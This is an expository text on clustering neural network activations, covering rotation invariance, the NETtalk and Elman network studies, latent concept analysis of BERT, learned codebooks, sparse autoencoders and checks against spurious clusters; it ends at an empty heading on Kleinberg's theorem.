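In the example, only unit 2 separates {a,c} from {b,d}. The two groups interleave on unit 1. The tree does not show this, and a better clustering algorithm could not recover it, because replacing the vectors with distances discarded the information.

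A rotation of activation space is a matrix $R$ with $R^{\mathsf T}R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix (and with determinant 1, which excludes mirror images). For any two activation vectors $x$ and $y$,

$$\lVert Rx-Ry \rVert^2 = (x-y)^{\mathsf T} R^{\mathsf T} R\, (x-y) = (x-y)^{\mathsf T}(x-y) = \lVert x-y \rVert^2$$

The rotation leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. The linkages depend only on these distances, either directly or, for Ward linkage, through sums of squares that can be calculated from them. The rotation therefore doesn't change the tree.

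Rotate the four points by 45 degrees, which replaces the readings $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$:

| Input | Unit 1 after rotation | Unit 2 after rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| b | −0.42 | 0.71 |
| c | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| d | −0.26 | 0.87 |

The distances from a to c and from b to d are still 0.21 and 0.23, and the dendrogram is the same, but now *both* units separate {a,c} from {b,d}. Switching off unit 2 would remove this distinction in the original layer, but in the rotated layer unit 1 would still carry it.

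Rotating the activations also leaves k-means clusters unchanged, because the centroids rotate with the points, and it leaves cosine distances unchanged, because rotations preserve lengths and angles. For the same reason, principal component analysis loses information only when the analyst drops directions, not when it rotates the axes. Standardising is an exception. It rescales each unit separately, so standardising before a rotation can give different distances from standardising after it. Even then, the resulting tree doesn't show individual units.

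The invariance that helps in comparing separately trained networks is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to change a network's behaviour by acting on particular units. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) searched three language models for small sets of neurons that would make the model carry out a task, such as translating a word from English into French. Across 12 tasks, changing between 1 and 64 neurons was typically enough, which is fewer than 0.1% of those they considered. They found these neurons using individual activations and estimates of how changing each neuron would affect the output, neither of which is in a table of distances between inputs.

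The following table lists the losses in order, with their effect on the four inputs.

| Step | What it discards | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a layer and inputs | Other layers, and responses to inputs outside the sample | Without c, a gap appears between b and d on unit 1 |
| Record the vectors | The weights, the order of processing, and any units left out | Without unit 2, a's nearest neighbour is b instead of c |
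| Average over occurrences | Differences between occurrences, including effects of context | Averaging a with d, and b with c, keeps 0.2% of the variance on unit 1 |
| Rescale or reduce | How strongly each unit varied, or the directions with little variance | After standardising, b is only slightly farther from a than c is |
| Calculate distances | Which unit is which, and with cosine distance also the strength of the response | A rotated layer has the same six Euclidean distances |
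| Build a tree | Most of the individual distances | With single linkage, a and d merge at 0.12 but are 0.33 apart |
| Run k-means instead | Nested groups, and all distances within and between clusters | Starting from c and d gives {a,b,c} and {d} |
| Cut the tree | The merge heights and all finer or coarser groupings | {a,b} and {c,d} look as distinct as {a,c} and {b,d} |
| Label the groups | Variation inside each group | A label for {a,b,c} taken from b hides that c is closer to d than to a |

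## What clustering revealed in two early networks

In NETtalk, the spelling-to-sound network, clustering the hidden activations separated vowels from consonants. In Elman's word-prediction network, it separated nouns from verbs, with finer groups inside each. Neither network's input coding contained these categories, so they must have come from elsewhere in the training material.

### How NETtalk learned to pronounce

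Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, describe a network with 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. The input is a window of seven letters. Each position has 29 units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one is on at a time. The network must produce the phoneme (the distinctive speech sound) for the middle letter. The other six letters provide the context the network needs to give the c in "cat" a k sound and the c in "city" an s sound. The window then moves one letter along.

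The output units code each phoneme as a combination of 21 articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes the sound, such as how high the tongue is. Five more units code stress and syllable boundaries. The output rarely matches any phoneme's code exactly, so the researchers took as the network's answer the phoneme whose code was at the smallest angle to the output.

They used two training sets. The first was 1,024 words of a young child's recorded conversation. After 50 passes through it, the network got 95% of the phonemes right, and it scored 78% on the child's next 439 words, which were new to it. The second was the 1,000 most common words in a dictionary of 20,012 words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on these and 77% on the whole dictionary without further training. A network with no hidden units reached 82% on the 1,000 words.

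The scores on new words show that the network had learned regularities in English spelling, but not which ones. Sejnowski and Rosenberg argue that it could not have memorised the dictionary. They estimate that each of its 18,629 weights needs about 4 bits of precision, or about 80,000 bits in total, while the dictionary takes up nearly 2,000,000. This argument is weaker for the network whose activations they clustered, because it had trained only on the 1,000 common words. Those words are a twentieth of the dictionary, so they take up about 100,000 bits, and probably less because common words tend to be short, compared with 80,000 for the weights.

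### Two trees for NETtalk

About 20% of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities. The researchers therefore looked at the whole layer. For each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as c pronounced as k, they averaged the layer's activation vectors over all its occurrences in the training words. This gave them 79 vectors of 80 values each, which they clustered using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

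The first split in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below that, the tree grouped the vowels mainly by letter and the consonants more by how similar they sound. The network's 95% accuracy on its training words doesn't reveal this structure, because a network that stored the 79 correspondences separately, with no two more alike than any others, could have scored just as well.

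Rosenberg analysed another version on his own in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*. This version had one output unit for each phoneme instead of units for articulatory features, so all pairs of phonemes had equally similar target codes. He trained it on 16,000 dictionary words and recorded its activations on 1,000 new ones, where it got 90% of the phonemes and 49% of the whole words right. He then excluded the wrong guesses and averaged the activation vectors for each of 48 phonemes across all its contexts.

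He measured distance as $1-r$, where $r$ is the correlation between two average vectors. This equals the cosine distance between the vectors after subtracting from each the mean of its 80 values. He called his linkage "centroid", but the method he defined is average linkage. Complete linkage gave similar results.

| | Sejnowski and Rosenberg | Rosenberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output coding | Articulatory features | One unit per phoneme |
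| Training words | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Vectors clustered | 79 letter-to-sound correspondences | 48 phonemes |
| Distance | Euclidean | $1-r$ |
| First split | Vowels and consonants | Vowels and consonants, with two exceptions |
| Groups of vowels | Mainly by letter | By tongue position |
| Groups of consonants | More by sound | Mainly by letter |

The first split is nearly the same in both trees, but the finer groups follow almost opposite principles. In Rosenberg's tree, the vowels divide into front vowels, as in "beat" and "bet", and back vowels, as in "boot" and "father", and then by tongue height. The consonants group by their usual spelling. One group contains the first sounds of "test", "thin", "this", "chin" and "shin". English sometimes spells each of these sounds with a t, including the "sh" sound, as in "nation".

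The two analyses differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference reversed the finer groups. For the consonants, the output coding is a likely cause, because only the first network's targets gave similar-sounding consonants similar codes.

### Rosenberg's factor analysis and the network's errors

Rosenberg checked the vowel groups with factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements with a few underlying factors. An item's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. For ten simple vowels, three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The low vowels in "caught", "father" and "bat" had the highest loadings on the first factor, the back vowels in "boot" and "book" on the second, and the front vowels in "beat" and "bit" on the third.

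He then used the loadings to predict the textbook values for each vowel's tongue height and place of articulation (how far forward in the mouth the speaker makes it). Both sets of predictions correlated with the textbook values at 0.96, so each explained about 92% of the variance. This result is strong, but less impressive than it looks, because three random predictors would on average explain a third of the variance in ten values.

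The network's errors followed a similar pattern. Rosenberg recorded how often the network guessed each phoneme for each target and clustered the phonemes by these guesses. The network mostly confused vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants. The simple vowels formed three main groups, which he described as front, back and not high. Predictions of place and height from the errors correlated with the textbook values at 0.87 and 0.85, both just short of statistical significance.

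This match is useful evidence because the averages behind the first tree left out the wrong guesses, so the errors could not have produced its groups. But the network hardly ever confused most of the phonemes, so the errors support the finer groups mainly for vowels.

Nobody had given this network information about tongues or mouths, so Rosenberg looked for the source of the pattern in the dictionary. He counted how often each letter spelled each of the ten vowels. The vowel in "boot" is spelled with o 46% of the time and u 51%, and the vowel in "book" is split evenly between o and u. The vowels in "beat" and "bit" share e, i and y. Vowels that are close together in the mouth tend to have similar spellings. Predictions from these spelling frequencies correlated with place at 0.95 and with height at 0.79, though the height result was not significant. Rosenberg suggested that the network might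 need several letters to determine a vowel's height.

As far as he knew, nobody had described this regularity of English before. He found it through the cluster analysis, although he could have found it without a network by counting spellings. The regularity also makes the two trees' vowel groupings less contradictory, since grouping vowels by letter and by tongue position gives partly the same result.

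### Where the vowel–consonant split came from

Verschure (1992) objected in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* that NETtalk's designers had built the split between vowels and consonants into the output coding. In the original version, the feature "tensed" describes nine vowels and no consonants, and "voiced" describes 21 consonants and one vowel. Of the 24 features he lists, 8 occur in both classes. Verschure adds in *Connectionist explanation* that networks with different random starts would naturally develop the same groups because they all had the same targets.

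He is right that the first tree can't show that the network would have learned the distinction without its output coding. But Rosenberg's version produced almost the same split without any articulatory features. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) describes a network that also had one output unit per phoneme, with 300 hidden units, trained on 2,998 one-syllable words. Vowels, consonants and silent letters again formed separate groups.

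Spelling is the most likely source of the distinction between vowels and consonants in these later networks. In Rosenberg's count, the letters a, e, i, o, u and y account for at least 99.9% of the spellings of each of his ten vowel sounds. The input coding doesn't mark these six letters as a class, but they share many pronunciations with one another and few with other letters. A network trained on English words can learn the distinction from this pattern.

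Spelling also affected the finer groups in Bullinaria's network. The network pronounced every training word correctly, but clustering grouped its activations for the irregular word "give" with those for "gibe", which has a similar spelling but a different vowel sound. An analyst could not have inferred this grouping from the network's accuracy, and one who saw only the tree might have wrongly concluded that the network mispronounced "give".

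### Comparing networks from different random starts

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated their clustering on three networks with different random starts. They could not match up individual units, but the trees showed the same hierarchies, with some differences in detail. They concluded that what such networks have in common lies in groups of units, not in single units or connections. Philosophers later took up this result.

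They reported no numerical measure of how well the three trees agreed. They also didn't compare the trees with ones from untrained networks, which would have shown how much agreement to expect from the architecture and inputs alone. That agreement can be high. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) measured the similarity between small language models trained on the same text from different random starts. On a scale where 1 means identical arrangements, the trained models scored from 0.69 to 0.90 depending on the text, but a pair of untrained networks scored 0.67.

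Later comparisons agree with the NETtalk result about broad structure. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped the tokens of four language models trained from different random starts, using a statistic other than distance between activations. The large-scale layout was very similar in all four, but one event in its development occurred in only two. The finding that individual units did not match has held up less well, since *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports that individual features in image networks partly match across random starts.

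### Elman's word-prediction network

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, asked whether a network could discover classes of words from their order in sentences. His network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Another 150 units, called context units, fed the previous step's hidden activations back into the hidden layer.

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. It used 13 classes of nouns and verbs, and templates such as a human noun followed by an eating verb and a food noun ("man eat cookie"). He joined the sentences into one stream of 27,534 words, with nothing marking where each sentence ended.

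Each word had its own input unit, which was on for that word and off for all others. The codes of any two words therefore differ in two places, and the distance between them is always $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. "Boy" is as far from "girl" as it is from "smash", so clustering the input codes would reveal no groups.

The network went through the stream six times, predicting the next word at each step. It could not always be right, because several words can follow "man eat". Its error against the word that actually came next was 0.88, hardly better than the 1.0 it would get with all its outputs off. Elman therefore compared the outputs with how often each word followed each sentence opening, and by this measure the error was only 0.053.

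The network had evidently learned roughly which words were likely to come next. But it could have done so by memorising the continuations of each opening separately, without treating any words as a class. To find out, Elman fixed the weights, ran the stream through once more, and averaged each word's activation vectors over all its contexts. The tree of the 29 averages had these main groups:

- *Verbs* divided into those that never take a direct object, those that always do, and those that sometimes do.
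- *Animate nouns* divided into humans ("man", "woman", "boy", "girl") and animals. The animals divided again into small ones ("mouse", "cat", "dog") and large ones ("lion", "dragon", "monster").
- *Inanimate nouns* included food ("bread", "cookie", "sandwich"), breakable things ("glass", "plate") and a group with "car", "book" and "rock".

The input codes contained none of these distinctions, but Elman had built most of them into the sentence templates, so the network could recover them from word order. Separate checks are needed to tell whether the tree shows anything beyond such word statistics. The label "large animals" is Elman's interpretation, as the sentences contained no information about size. His program calls this class aggressive nouns, and in its templates only members of this class eat people and animals. Elman acknowledges that the network had no access to what the words refer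 to, and repeats a colleague's comparison with learning a language by listening to the radio.

The templates determine both which words occur together and their order, so the tree can't show which mattered more. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) separated the two by altering the training text of more recent language models. Replacing words harmed noun learning more, while shuffling word order harmed verb learning more.

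### A new word and individual occurrences

Elman also tested the trained network on an invented word, "zog", whose input code the network had never received. He generated 10,000 new sentences with "zog" in place of "man" and ran them through the network without further training. In the new tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been, among the human nouns.

The context units probably explain most of this. The code for "zog" likely used one of the two spare input units. If so, training had never changed that unit's weights, because backpropagation doesn't update the weights from an inactive unit. The network would then have learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the words before it must have determined its place in the clustering.

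In a footnote, Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that words of the same class will have similar average vectors because they follow similar words. This could happen even in a network that had learned nothing. Plate recommended clustering the individual occurrences to check that each lies closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words.

Elman did this for the whole stream, which involves about 379 million pairwise distances. No occurrence of any word ended up in another word's branch, and the branches were arranged as in the tree of averages, so averaging had not created the groups. But the result doesn't show that training created them, because Elman reported no tree for an untrained network.

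The larger tree also showed differences that the averages had hidden. With some exceptions, occurrences of "boy" at the start of a sentence were grouped together, as were those at the end, which were grouped further by the words before them. Occurrences of "girl" were arranged in much the same way, so the network represented a word's position similarly for both words while keeping the two words apart.

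## Clustering the activations of language models

Current language models, like Elman's network, produce a different activation vector for a word in each new context, so researchers usually cluster a separate vector for each occurrence. The groups often match categories that people recognise, such as the names of baseball players. However, hierarchical clustering runs out of memory at a few hundred thousand vectors, and a partition gives each vector only one label. Newer methods each address one of these problems.

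### Latent concept analysis

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, set the pattern for later studies. They ran 250,000 sentences of news text through BERT and recorded a vector for each word at each of the model's 12 layers. If BERT split a word into several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors. They clustered each layer's vectors separately with Ward linkage and cut each tree into 1,000 groups, which they called latent concepts.

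The researchers chose 1,000 clusters themselves because the elbow and silhouette methods gave unreliable results. They looked for a number that avoided both huge clusters and many tiny ones. To save memory, they had also reduced about 5 million tokens to 210,000 by dropping grammatical words such as "the" and "of", as well as words that occurred only once or more than ten times. We therefore can't use their clusters to learn how BERT represents the most common words in English.

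Three annotators examined 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful, with fairly good agreement (0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They used 174 different labels, 152 of which concerned meaning. Some distinctions were finer than a standard set of tags would allow. For example, BERT's decimal numbers formed one cluster for percentages and a neighbouring one for sums of money. Another cluster contained "housekeeper" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "aunt", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's gender.

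Dalvi and colleagues also compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised this to 50%. Another category, the pattern of capital letters, matched 23%, and no other matched more than 10%. An analyst who tested only for standard grammatical tags would have missed much of what the annotators saw.

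*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) used the same clustering to explain individual predictions. It finds the tokens that most influenced a prediction and shows the user the other members of their clusters. To assign new tokens to clusters, Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier, which reached a precision of 75% on examples it had not been trained on. They had first tried picking the nearest centroid, but this was inaccurate because the clusters had irregular shapes. A centroid can therefore summarize a cluster poorly even when people find the cluster meaningful.

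### The cost of scale

Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of vectors, which soon becomes impractical for language models. A million vectors, about one for each token in eight novels, have 500 billion pairwise distances, which take up 2 terabytes at four bytes each. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors need about 400 gigabytes of memory.

K-means avoids this because it compares each vector only with the centroids. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* used it with 350 clusters on three models trained on code: CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite. The data were about 310,000 tokens from 30,000 pieces of code. The researchers first removed tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`, because these would have dominated the clusters. They later also discarded any cluster with more than 15,000 members.

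In CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a single syntactic tag at the 90% threshold, compared with 30% for parts of speech in BERT. But code has a much more rigid grammar than English. A token such as `==` nearly always has the same role, so a cluster of comparison operators gets a consistent tag even if the model has learned little syntax. The clusters also changed with further training, which is better evidence that they reflect the model. They matched 36 different tags before the researchers trained CodeBERT to label syntax and 55 afterwards.

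A language model wrote most of the labels for this study. When the model couldn't see the surrounding code, it called `<` an opening bracket where the symbol restricted a type, so the researchers added context and worked examples to the instructions. They reduced its 1,724 raw labels to 43. People scored 37 percentage points higher on a measure of how well they could explain predictions when they saw the clusters of influential tokens as well as the tokens themselves. But 21 clusters had no clear role, and some mixed control flow, error handling and variable names and fit no single tag.

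### Learned codebooks

A codebook is a fixed list of vectors, and each activation vector is assigned to its nearest entry. The centroids from k-means form a codebook. Two recent methods instead learn the entries together with a small network that reconstructs activations from them.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* trains such a system on one layer in three steps:

1. An encoder slightly transforms the activation vector $h$ into a new vector $z$.
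2. The program finds the codebook entry $e$ nearest to $z$, out of 400.
3. A decoder uses $e$ alone to produce $\hat h$, a reconstruction of $h$.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce

$$\lVert h-\hat h \rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert z-e \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second penalises encoder outputs that lie far from every entry. Each entry moves towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it, much as a centroid does in k-means. The program processes the data in small batches, so its memory use hardly grows with the number of vectors.

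The researchers compared the costs on vectors from Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model, for movie reviews:

| Method | Largest completed run | Time | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical clustering | 200,000 vectors | 3.5 hours for 100,000 | 229 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 vectors | 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Learned codebook | 500,000 vectors | 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |

Either alternative solves the problem for a dataset of this size. The codebook's advantage over k-means is that it uses less memory, but an analyst could also reduce k-means' memory use by running it in batches.

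*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* changes the third step. Its decoder reconstructs the activations of a later layer, for example layer 12 from layer 8 in BERT. This is meant to group vectors by what the model later computes from them. But the decoder also receives the original vectors from the earlier layer, so the codebook entries don't have to contain all the information needed for the reconstruction.

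The groups depend strongly on context. In the movie reviews, the word "entertainment" was assigned to one entry when the review was negative and to another when it was positive. Negative reviews supplied 91% of the tokens assigned to the first entry, and positive reviews supplied 97% of those assigned to the second.

### Tests that remove a concept

A cluster can look meaningful and still have nothing to do with the model's prediction. Both codebook studies therefore removed a concept from the activations and measured the effect. If $v$ is the vector for the concept (a centroid or codebook entry, say), the edited activation vector is

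$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

This subtracts the component of $h$ along $v$. The more this changes the prediction, the more faithful the researchers consider the explanation.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* ran this test with four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) on three tasks: judging movie reviews, detecting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. The learned codebook produced the largest change in the model's confidence in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and k-means did in the other 5. The codebook's clearest gain was on toxic comments with Llama, where it changed confidence by 0.123, compared with 0.080 for hierarchical clustering and 0.050 for k-means.

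Many of the other differences were small. For news topics with Qwen, all three methods scored between 0.195 and 0.203. Starting the codebook from random values instead of spread-out data points raised its score to 0.226, so the starting values mattered more there than the choice of method. These results are good evidence that the two methods that need less compute can replace hierarchical clustering, but weak evidence about which of the two is better.

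In the cross-layer study, the researchers instead trained a separate classifier on the model's sentence vectors and measured how far its accuracy fell when they removed a concept. The cross-layer codebook caused the largest fall in 5 of 12 combinations, hierarchical clustering in 3, a single-layer codebook in 2, and sparse autoencoders in 2. With Llama, hierarchical clustering caused a larger fall than the cross-layer codebook on all three tasks. As a control, the researchers removed a different codebook entry, which reduced accuracy less in 8 of 9 settings.

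The most dramatic result was for movie reviews with RoBERTa, where accuracy dropped from about 88% to 6%. A classifier with no information about a review would be right half the time. At 6% it was almost always wrong, so the edited vectors still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. The edit evidently reversed the classifier's answers instead of erasing the information they depended on. The drop shows that the direction matters to the classifier, but its size is a poor measure of how much information the concept contained.

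The researchers also tested whether the concepts help people predict the model's answers. Fourteen annotators looked at word clouds for 19 movie reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guessed whether the model had called each one positive or negative. They matched the model's answer 78% of the time with the cross-layer codebook and 54% with hierarchical clustering. Random guessing would give about 50%. The sample is small, but it suggests that a cluster can have a recognisable theme and still barely help a reader predict the model's answer.

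### One label or several directions

K-means replaces an activation vector with a single centroid. A sparse autoencoder, the main alternative for language models, replaces it with a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$\text{k-means: } x \approx c_j \qquad\qquad \text{sparse autoencoder: } x \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $c_j$ is the nearest centroid, $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are the directions, and most of the weights $z_i$ are zero for any given input. Researchers usually call each direction a feature and hope that it stands for one recognisable property.

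The difference between k-means and a sparse autoencoder matters most when properties combine freely. Suppose a layer records ten independent yes-or-no properties, and each adds 1 along its own axis when present. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible vectors, so k-means needs 1,024 clusters to represent them all exactly, while a sparse autoencoder needs only ten directions. With fewer clusters, k-means cannot separate all the vectors. For example, grouping them by five of the properties takes 32 clusters and keeps half the variance, and each further property doubles the number of clusters.

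This advantage disappears if only one property can be present at a time. For example, a layer that encoded only which of 1,024 words was the most recent in the text would need about as many directions as clusters.

Many of BERT's clusters combine several properties. Dalvi and colleagues describe a group of German football players' first names that all begin a sentence. They would give it four labels, for nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. The partition doesn't record that this group shares its sentence position with some groups and its sport with others. A tree could show one of these relationships by putting two groups on the same branch, but it couldn't also put either group on another branch for a different property.

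*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) relates k-means to sparse autoencoders. K-means is equivalent to a very simple autoencoder that encodes each vector as the number of its cluster and decodes that number as the centroid. A sparse autoencoder generalises this by letting several directions be active at once, with adjustable weights. With 400 directions, 10 of them active at a time, it has about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ possible combinations, whereas k-means with 400 centroids has 400 clusters.

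*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a deliberately small sparse autoencoder as a clustering method, to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning. The researchers set the number of directions to the number of types of reasoning step they expected, and used a second setting to limit how many types could occur in one sentence.

Budd and colleagues also proved that a sparse autoencoder is less accurate than the best method of a more general kind, which gives each cluster its own centroid and local directions. In a small test on 100 points in three clusters, the sparse autoencoder had a lower error than k-means but a higher error than k-means with one local direction per cluster. However, the more accurate method's clusters don't share directions. A weight of 2 on the first direction in one cluster is unrelated to a weight of 2 on the first direction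 in another, so an analyst can't use the weights to follow one property across the whole layer.

### Curved concepts

Sparse autoencoders work best when each property corresponds to a straight line in activation space, but some properties don't. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B as it processed sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week. The activations for the days lay on a loop, in calendar order. Those for ages, temperatures and colours also formed smooth curves or surfaces, which the researchers call manifolds.

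They then tested whether the model uses these shapes by moving its activations gradually between the centroids for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's output changed smoothly. The centroids were useful here because each one marks a location on the curve, which a single direction doesn't.

Sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the curves but tended to break them into pieces. Some features responded to one stretch of a curve, several others covered the same stretch, and no single feature showed the overall shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this explains why changing one feature often has weak or erratic effects on a model, since the change pushes the activations off the curve.

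Clustering also divides a curve into separate groups. If the days of the week lie around a circle and each has its own cluster, the cluster labels don't show that Sunday lies between Saturday and Monday, although an analyst can recover this from the distances between the centroids. With too few clusters, a centroid can also be misleading. If one cluster contains all seven days, spaced evenly around the circle, its centroid is the centre, where none of the days lies.

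In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) used a clustering method that allows for curved groups. They sampled 100,000 token positions from each of nine models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. For each layer, they scaled the vectors to length 1 and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together. They then applied HDBSCAN, the density-based method that can leave points unassigned. Their version also lets a token belong partly to a cluster.

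In the median case, only 45% of the tokens fell into a cluster. The share was about 65% in early layers and 40% in later ones. Even a method that allows irregularly shaped clusters left most of the later layers' activations ungrouped, and conclusions about the clusters may not apply to the rest. UMAP also changes distances considerably, so groups that are well separated after the reduction may not be well separated in the original layer.

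The researchers also used the clusters to compare layers and models. Neighbouring layers should resemble each other more than distant ones, and the cluster-based score showed this clearly. A layer's more similar neighbour scored 2.5 standard deviations above the layer's average, compared with 1.3 for a widely used linear measure. The cluster-based score was high between Qwen models of different sizes but low between model families. English and Mandarin shared clusters most strongly in Qwen, less in Llama and not at all in GPT-2. Incomplete coverage matters less for these comparisons than for explaining individual predictions.

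### Direct comparisons of clusters and sparse autoencoders

*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* favors clusters over sparse autoencoders for robotics because sparse autoencoders need large amounts of training data. It is harder to determine whether clusters also give better explanations.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* compared its codebook with ready-made sparse autoencoders for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. The researchers used the autoencoders in two ways. In one, they grouped tokens by their most active feature and removed the group's average vector. In the other, they switched off the five most active features directly. The table gives the change in the model's confidence:

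| Model and task | Learned codebook | Tokens grouped by top feature | Top five features switched off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, news | 0.444 | 0.338 | 0.207 |
| Qwen, toxic comments | 0.304 | 0.093 | 0.327 |
| Qwen, movie reviews | 0.296 | 0.058 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, news | 0.180 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Gemma, toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Gemma, movie reviews | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.013 |

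The codebook comes first in four of the six rows. But the comparison favours the codebook, because the researchers trained it on texts from each task and because grouping tokens by one feature ignores the combinations of features that sparse autoencoders are designed to capture. Switching off several features is a fairer test, and the autoencoder does better twice on that test.

In the cross-layer study, removing the ten most active features had almost no effect in Llama and Qwen, which the researchers attribute to concepts being split across many features. But for news topics in BERT, removing a single-layer sparse autoencoder's features reduced the classifier's accuracy to 27%, compared with 65% for the cross-layer codebook and 67% for hierarchical clustering.

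Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combined the two approaches. Their method starts with k-means and then learns ten local directions for each cluster, so that

$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

where $\mu_k$ is the cluster's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, and $z$ gives the position along them. They fitted models with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters to 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. At that scale, clustering no longer has the advantage of needing little data. In one cluster, the centre represented the word "National" in names, and the local directions separated sports leagues from government committees.

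The researchers judged 96% of this method's decomposition interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. These figures aren't fully comparable because the checks differed. For the local part, annotators checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours had something in common. For the autoencoders, a language model checked whether an existing description of each feature fitted the text.

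Their intervention tests are more informative. The task was to find the part of an activation vector that holds a particular piece of information, such as the continent a place is in, and to change the model's answer by altering only that part. The combined method beat sparse autoencoders on all eight tests. For continents in Gemma, it scored 86% and the autoencoder scored 72%. A method that used labelled examples to find the directions did better than the combined method on six of the eight tests.

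Shafran and colleagues then repeated the tests on Gemma with the centroids alone, which is close to ordinary clustering. The scores for continent, country and language hardly changed, but the score on multiple-choice questions, where the model has to track the correct answer's position, fell from 80% to 39%. Ordinary clustering of these activations would have found the continents but missed much of the information about which answer to choose.

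## Checking that clusters are not produced by the algorithm or the training data

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the data contain any. Even real groups may come from the inputs or the training text and show little about what the network learned. Analysts can check the algorithm by rerunning it on resampled and shuffled data and by trying other algorithms. To check the data, they can see whether the same groups appear when they cluster the inputs, the statistics of the training text and the activations of an untrained copy of the network.

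### Why distances even out in many dimensions

K-means with $k=12$ divides any large set of points into 12 clusters, even random points from a single cloud. Such clusters are harder to tell from real ones in large layers, because distances between inputs become more alike as the number of units grows.

Suppose a layer has $n$ units that vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of $n$ terms, one per unit, and each term has an average of 2 and a variance of 8. Averages and variances both add up, so the squared distance has an average of $2n$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8n}$. Its relative spread is

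$$\frac{\sqrt{8n}}{2n} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For the distance itself the relative spread is about half of this, $1/\sqrt{2n}$. That is 10% for 50 units and 1% for 5,000.

This can hide real groups. Suppose two groups of inputs differ on only one unit, where their averages are 4 standard deviations apart. That difference adds 16 to the average squared distance between the groups, however many other units there are:

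| Units | Average squared distance within a group | Standard deviation | Added between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 50 | 100 | 20 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 16 |

With two units the groups are obvious. With 5,000, the difference between them is less than a tenth of the random variation.

Not every large layer has this problem. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on each of the 5,000 units, the difference adds 5,000 to the squared distance between them, which is 25 times the random variation. Units in real networks are also correlated, so a layer has fewer independent directions than units. But the analyst rarely knows in advance how many units differ between the groups, so there is good reason to reduce the number of dimensions first. In the table's example, the one useful unit has a variance of 5 if the groups are equally large, and every other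 unit has a variance of 1. Principal component analysis would therefore keep the useful unit, given enough inputs.

### A few units can dominate

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, often have the opposite problem. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that a few dimensions of their hidden states have far higher averages and variances than the rest. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, divides each dimension by its standard deviation for this reason.

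If 3 units out of 1,000 have a standard deviation 50 times that of the others, they account for 88% of the average squared distance between activation vectors. The distances then vary widely, and k-means may return clear groups that mainly reflect those 3 units. The analyst can check for this by calculating each unit's share of the total variance before clustering. If a few units dominate, the analyst should also cluster the standardised activations and report which groups remain.

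### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

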